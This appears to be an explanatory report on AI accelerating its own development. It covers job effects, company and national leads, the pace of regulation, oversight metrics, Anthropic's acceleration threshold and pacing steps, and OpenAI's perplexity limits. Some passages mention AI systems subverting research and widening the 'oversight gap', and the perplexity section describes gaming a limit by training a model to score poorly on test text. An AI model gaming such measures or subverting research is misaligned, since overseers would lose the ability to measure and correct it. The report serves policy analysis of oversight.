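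Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI "is following the same playbook", but with office work in place of factory work, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, disagrees in *AI versus the China Shock*. It compares the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with workers in jobs where AI could speed up at least half of the tasks:

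| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| Have an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Were among the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most affected local areas, compared with the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

These differences matter because well-paid workers recovered from the China shock much better. Over the following 16 years, the lowest-paid third of manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of earnings, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. A shock spread across the country also leaves more healthy businesses nearby to hire people.

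The economist David Autor, who led much of the research on the China shock, says in an interview with Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, that AI is similarly "a big change that can happen quickly". But he expects AI to change jobs within industries, whereas imports wiped out entire industries at once. Imports also hurt American firms, while AI lowers many firms' costs. Autor points out that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a "clerical shock", because the losses were not concentrated in one place. Dispersed losses attract less attention, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the people who lose their jobs.

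EIG says its conclusion could be wrong if AI displaces workers much faster than imports did, or displaces a much larger share of them. It thinks it unlikely that both will happen, partly because replacing millions of workers would take a huge number of data centres. That argument is weaker if AI research accelerates, since each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work. EIG also argues that central banks could respond to widespread job losses by cutting interest rates, which could do little when the losses from imports were concentrated in a few factory towns. Lower rates would support spending, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for retraining.

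Education may also protect workers less than it did in earlier shocks, when skilled workers recovered by moving to other skilled jobs. If AI became good at most office work within a few years, many of those jobs would be disappearing too.

### Employment up to late 2026

AI has not caused widespread job losses so far, but young people in some occupations are finding fewer openings. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it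 had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), and older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. A small part of it came from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. The gap appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is steady or rising in those where AI mostly assists people.

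Other data also suggest that the problem is getting hired:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find a new job.
- Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that workers in highly exposed occupations have seen larger declines in the rate at which they find jobs.
- In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively is about the same as elsewhere, partly because fewer people are leaving their jobs.

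Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method of adjustment.

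Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find little effect. Using a national survey, they found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, when AI was more widely used at work than in any previous summer. This was true compared with earlier summers, and compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

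Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also include graduates in every kind of occupation, so a large effect in some of them could be hard to see in the total.

National totals are even less informative. American unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that November (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the year, but the labour force shrank by 1 million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Levy Yeyati's model predicts that rapid automation would make people leave the labour force, and those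 people don't count as unemployed. Economists quoted by Carbonaro explain the shrinking labour force more simply, by an ageing population and less immigration.

The employment gap has not started to widen faster. It grew to 15% in the 32 months up to July 2025, or about 0.5 percentage points a month, and by another 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 0.4 a month. According to METR, the pace of AI progress at Anthropic roughly doubled during those 11 months. Firms may take a year or more to change their hiring after a new model appears, so the faster progress could still affect the gap later.

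### Leads between companies

A company with slightly better AI can do research slightly faster, which could improve its AI further and leave its rivals behind. Whether this happens depends on the returns to research, *r*. Suppose AI does all the research at two companies, and they follow the same path six months apart. Neither adds computing power or learns from the other. With no penalty for parallel work and a first doubling that takes six months, the leader's algorithms would be more efficient than the follower's by these factors:

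| Doublings the leader has completed | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 18 | 1.03 | 2 | 43 |

The follower is always six months behind, but the amount of progress made in those six months grows over time if *r* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

A company could also pull ahead by automating its research first. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading company's algorithms become about four times as efficient every year. The essay considers cases in which automated research raises this to 4.8, 8 or 40 times, and calls the last unlikely. If only one company had automated researchers, after a year its algorithms would be 1.2, 2 or 10 times as efficient as those of an otherwise equal rival.

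The lead is likely to last longer if the company keeps its strongest models to itself. Once it sells a model, rivals can use that model in their own research and train their models on its answers. But an unsold model brings in no money from customers, and the company needs money to buy more chips. If the company held back its best models for long, it would have to persuade investors to keep funding it.

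Ideas also spread between companies when researchers change jobs, because they know which methods worked and which failed at their old employer. AI companies offer top researchers pay worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Hyperdimensional. Rivals can also learn from seeing that a new ability is possible, because they then know it is worth looking for.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are some months behind the best commercial ones. As long as this delay stays the same, no company can lead everyone else by more than that many months. But when progress is faster, the same delay means a larger gap in capability. If models improve by 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model six months behind scores 6 points lower, and at twice that pace it scores 12 points lower.

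There is little evidence on whether AI companies' leads over each other are growing. METR found that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. If both had started at 12 points a year, Anthropic would now gain about 11 points a year on Google DeepMind, equivalent to five times as much effective compute. But the two companies use different indexes, and neither finding shows which company had better models at the start.

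### Leads between countries

A government with a lead in AI could use it for hacking, intelligence and weapons design, and could benefit from a stronger economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power, and give the hypothetical example of the US government alone having vastly superior AI.

Compute matters more between countries than between companies, because a country can't easily copy another's chips. Suppose one country has a tenth of another's compute. Even with the same algorithms, its best model would score about 15 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal to 15 months of progress at 12 points a year. It would also run fewer experiments, which in Redwood Research's formula would slow its algorithmic progress to about a third of the other country's rate, if researchers in both countries work equally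 fast.

A country with less compute can partly catch up by copying algorithms, whether by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, or stealing a model. A lead that depends on secret algorithms could therefore disappear suddenly, while a lead in chips lasts until the other country can buy or make more. But if AI labour can easily substitute for the compute used for experiments, a country with fewer chips could still benefit from a strong feedback loop of its own.

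A lead in AI may give a country little military advantage, mainly because armed forces change slowly. A new fighter aircraft or submarine usually takes more than a decade to develop and build, so a country that is a year ahead in AI may lose its lead before it can put new weapons into service. Hacking is an exception, because a government can use a better model against foreign computers as soon as it has one. Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage, because they protect a weaker country from a stronger one unless AI helps the stronger one find and destroy them.

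Even if these doubts are justified, a government's belief that its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage could be dangerous. It gives the government a reason to act first, for example by sabotaging data centres or cutting off chip supplies. These arguments remain speculative, because no country has yet gained such a lead from AI that speeds up its own development.

### Laws and safety tests

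The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major rule can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start after that. When the Commission proposed the Act, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-3. By the time the Act entered into force, OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and legislators had added rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft did not cover.

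A law that took 40 months to make today would have to deal with more change than before. Anthropic released at least five new versions of Claude Opus within a year of version 4.5, a rate that would produce about 17 versions in 40 months. Some differ only slightly, so the pace of progress is a better guide than the number of versions. At twice the earlier pace, 40 months bring as much progress as 80 months used to.

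Safety testing has a similar problem on a shorter timescale, because a thorough assessment can be out of date before it is finished. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic in 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6 was released only ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a sudden rise in capability leaves less time to develop safeguards against AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

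They also see a political danger in rapid change. It might briefly give a small group much more power than lawmakers expected anyone to have, and the group could use that power to take control of the institutions meant to restrain it.

Institutions are not always slow, however. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the pandemic's start, and laws against fraud or negligence apply to new technology without being rewritten. But governments act quickly only when they recognise an emergency, and Hyperdimensional suggests that they might not recognise this one. The essay compares outsiders to someone by the road who hardly notices the difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

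### Opposition to data centres

Society can also slow AI development without passing a law about it. Residents often oppose data centres because of their noise or their use of water and electricity. They have stopped many projects in the United States, which also limits the supply of compute.

Opposition to data centres may have only a modest direct effect on AI progress. If it reduced the growth of training compute from fourfold to threefold a year, larger training runs would add about 7 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 9. That loss of about 2 points is much smaller than the roughly 11 points a year that Anthropic would have gained from its 1.9-fold speedup. The effect would be greater if companies also ran short of compute for experiments, and smaller if they built the same data centres elsewhere.

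AI companies can choose whether a chip shortage mainly affects their research or their customers. A company that expects its own AI to speed up research might keep most of its chips for that work and raise prices for customers or limit their use. Opposition to data centres would then slow the spread of AI through the economy more than it slowed research. In the longer run, lower sales would also leave less money for research.

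Cunningham and colleagues think forecasters should give more weight to political obstacles like these. They cite the reaction to Claude Mythos from the Trump administration, which had mostly left AI companies alone before then.

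## Attempts to monitor and limit the pace

Opposition to data centres slows AI development as a side effect. Anyone who wants to slow it deliberately, and only with good reason, first has to detect that AI is speeding up its own development. A faster pace alone is not enough evidence, so outsiders would also need to know how fast the supply of chips and staff is growing and how much of the research AI does.

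### Indicators of a self-sustaining loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some measure how far automation has gone, such as the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Others measure whether people still understand and control the work, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert the research.

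Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, but it can also widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can review. No single metric tracks all this, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining several. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

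Deciding when a company should act on such figures is harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that defect counts are lagging indicators, since they rise only after errors have happened. Anthropic has published metrics on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to intervene in what agents do, but has not proposed levels that would trigger limits.

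Cunningham and colleagues have a narrower aim, which is to find out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They list the data that AI companies could share for this purpose:

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Growth in total staff | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
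| Experiment compute | An estimate of its share of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Its share of all research spending, by area and over time |
| Compute for running AI in research | Growth in OpenAI's share for internal coding | The amount spent at any company |
| AI's contribution to research | Staff surveys and counts of code | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

The spending on AI that does research could be especially informative. If a company divides its budget so as to get the most research for its money, then in Cunningham and colleagues' model

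research gained per point = γ × *S*,

where *S* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI, and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of γ run from about 0.15 to 0.3, which makes a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies. Self-sustaining acceleration requires about 0.154 per point. If γ is 0.3, a company reaches this level when it spends about half of its research budget on running AI. If γ is 0.15, it would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget that way.

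Nobody outside the companies knows *S*, and the estimates of γ are out of date and combine two separate studies. This calculation therefore can't yet serve as a warning, but it could with better data on both numbers.

In its November primer, AISI warned that AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It added that as AI systems do more of the development work, each generation has more influence on the next. An indicator that took a year to compile could therefore describe research done by systems several generations old.

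### What companies publish and withhold

Companies have begun to disclose more. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading developers published separate accounts of AI building AI in the same week in September 2026. Independent accounts are still unusual, and the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an October report as a rare look at how companies pursue self-improving AI.

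Most published figures measure activity, such as the share of code that AI writes or the number of experiments per researcher. Companies mostly withhold the amounts of compute and money used for that activity. OpenAI, for example, published only the growth in the share of its research compute used for internal coding.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR metrics on each stage of training and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research for METR's study of the company. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also used the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders could learn little from such dates about how a model works, but they could use them to follow the pace inside a company without waiting for public releases.

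Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but totals can hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five equally fast companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the average would rise by only 20%.

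### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has defined a level of acceleration that should put it on alert. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
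2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A company can meet both conditions while people still direct its research. This matters because METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold as a change since the previous report.

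The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

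METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's other report, on the pace of progress, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

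These readings differ partly because the first condition is hard to apply. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, but its confidence interval extends well above two, and Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling. But METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic averaged 12 points a year in the earlier period but sustained 14 for part of it, a recent pace of 23 points would be 1.9 times the average and only 1.6 times the fastest rate.

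There is better evidence for the second condition. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the condition requires only that AI is a plausible explanation, and METR's findings meet that standard.

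Crossing the threshold may not slow anything down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the current policy drops Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. The company also set the threshold and can revise it, as it did between the two risk reports.

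The delay in reporting is another weakness. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Even so, outsiders would know much less without these reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose.

### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Calls to slow down have come from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent the US government a letter asking for a way to pace AI development, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Anthropic has also argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

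Anthropic took some steps alone on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, but would continue smaller-scale research. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

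The delayed training run means the next model will start helping researchers later, but the effect on the feedback loop is probably small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of six weeks.

A company can make up much of the lost time because its other work goes on. If Anthropic's chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, it will have about 15% more chips after six weeks. A training run that also used the extra chips would produce a model about 0.9 points better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 24 points a year, Anthropic would gain about 2.8 points in six weeks, so the extra chips could recover about a third of the delay. Better algorithms from the continuing research could recover much of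 the rest. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix security problems that would be harder to fix later.

The 14-day wait acts on the loop more directly, because it delays the use of each new model to build the next. Its effect depends on how long a development cycle takes. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.25 and no other inputs, the wait would have these effects if it lengthened every cycle by the full 14 days:

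| Development cycle | Growth in the effect of an improvement over a year, without the wait | With the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.56-fold | 1.51-fold |
| 10 weeks | 3.2-fold | 2.6-fold |

A fixed wait therefore slows a fast loop more than a slow one, which is useful in a safeguard against acceleration. The real effect would be smaller than in the table because researchers could keep using the previous model for those two weeks. The rule would also let Anthropic use the new model for safety research first. Chan and colleagues worry that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. A head start could offset a little of that disadvantage.

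The pause on releases protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use an unreleased model in its own research. The company may also have more chips for that research if fewer customers are using them. The pause would weaken the loop only later, if lost revenue left the company with less to spend on compute.

### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's proposal, made on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

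OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that gives it a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which is better. Unlike most benchmarks, this test needs no expert to write questions or grade answers, and scores improve smoothly as training runs get larger.

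Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Events of the past two years support the first and last objections. Reinforcement learning, the likely cause of much of the fast growth in time horizons, trains a model to complete tasks, not to predict ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way, or by giving them better tools. An upper limit is especially vulnerable to gaming because a company would want to score badly. It might, for example, train a model to predict the test text poorly while leaving its other abilities intact.

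The limits could restrain the feedback loop only if they covered the models that companies use internally. Otherwise, a company could keep its strongest systems for research. Even a limit on internal models would miss some progress if it measured only prediction, because improvements in coding and choosing experiments could still speed up research. A broader test would capture more of this progress, but companies would have to agree on it and keep replacing it as models reached the top score.

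### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

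Safety teams and auditors do not by themselves slow the loop or the release of products, but they could make later limits possible. An auditor with access to research spending and unreleased models could supply much of the data Cunningham and colleagues want and check whether a company kept to a 14-day wait. An auditor who examined only finished products would miss most of the loop, which runs on internal models. Existing company rules may also fail to cover internal models. Calvin says the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation contains no binding provisions on internal use.

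### The case against slowing

Amodei defends Anthropic partly by arguing against slowing down alone. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He believes this works far better for a company at the frontier. After the White House accord, Anthropic said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better. The argument is reasonable for one company, but no developer slows down if they all accept it.

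A slowdown also has drawbacks even if everyone takes part. It delays AI's benefits, including some that could reduce danger. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting when and how someone might attack with a biological weapon, which would help defenders prepare. Automated research could also produce better tools for overseeing AI. A general slowdown would delay these too, so limits on only dangerous abilities or capabilities research have an advantage if companies can separate these from other work.

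A long pause in training could make the next jump in AI capabilities larger. If companies stopped large training runs for a year while chip production continued to grow 3.3-fold, the first run afterwards could use 3.3 times as much compute, enough to add almost 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at once. Limiting the growth of chip supplies would avoid this, but it would also restrict everyone else who uses AI.

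A slowdown might be unnecessary if the loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues' September calibration suggests. But waiting for certainty would leave less time to act if that calibration proved wrong.

Competition is a harder problem. All six companies in Reuters' report are American, so their promises do not restrain developers elsewhere. Each of the six would also want evidence that the others were keeping to a joint limit. Proving compliance might require some of the information that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Auditors could examine it in confidence if rival companies trusted them.
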